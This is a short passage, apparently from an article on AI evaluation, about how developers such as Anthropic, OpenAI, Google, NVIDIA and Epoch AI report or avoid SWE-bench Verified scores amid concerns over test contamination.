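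In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opened with work the models had done before release, such as large software migrations and the design of three working electronic devices. Leaked test answers can't inflate results like these, but the results are hard to turn into a score for comparison with other models.

Other developers differ in what they publish. The June comparison table has no SWE-bench Verified score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but lists 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The research group Epoch AI still maintains a page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, but runs only 484 of the 500 problems and labels the test "Flawed". NVIDIA and the K2 Team focused on deleting test items from the training data, while the HRM-Text researchers still split their benchmarks by overlap.
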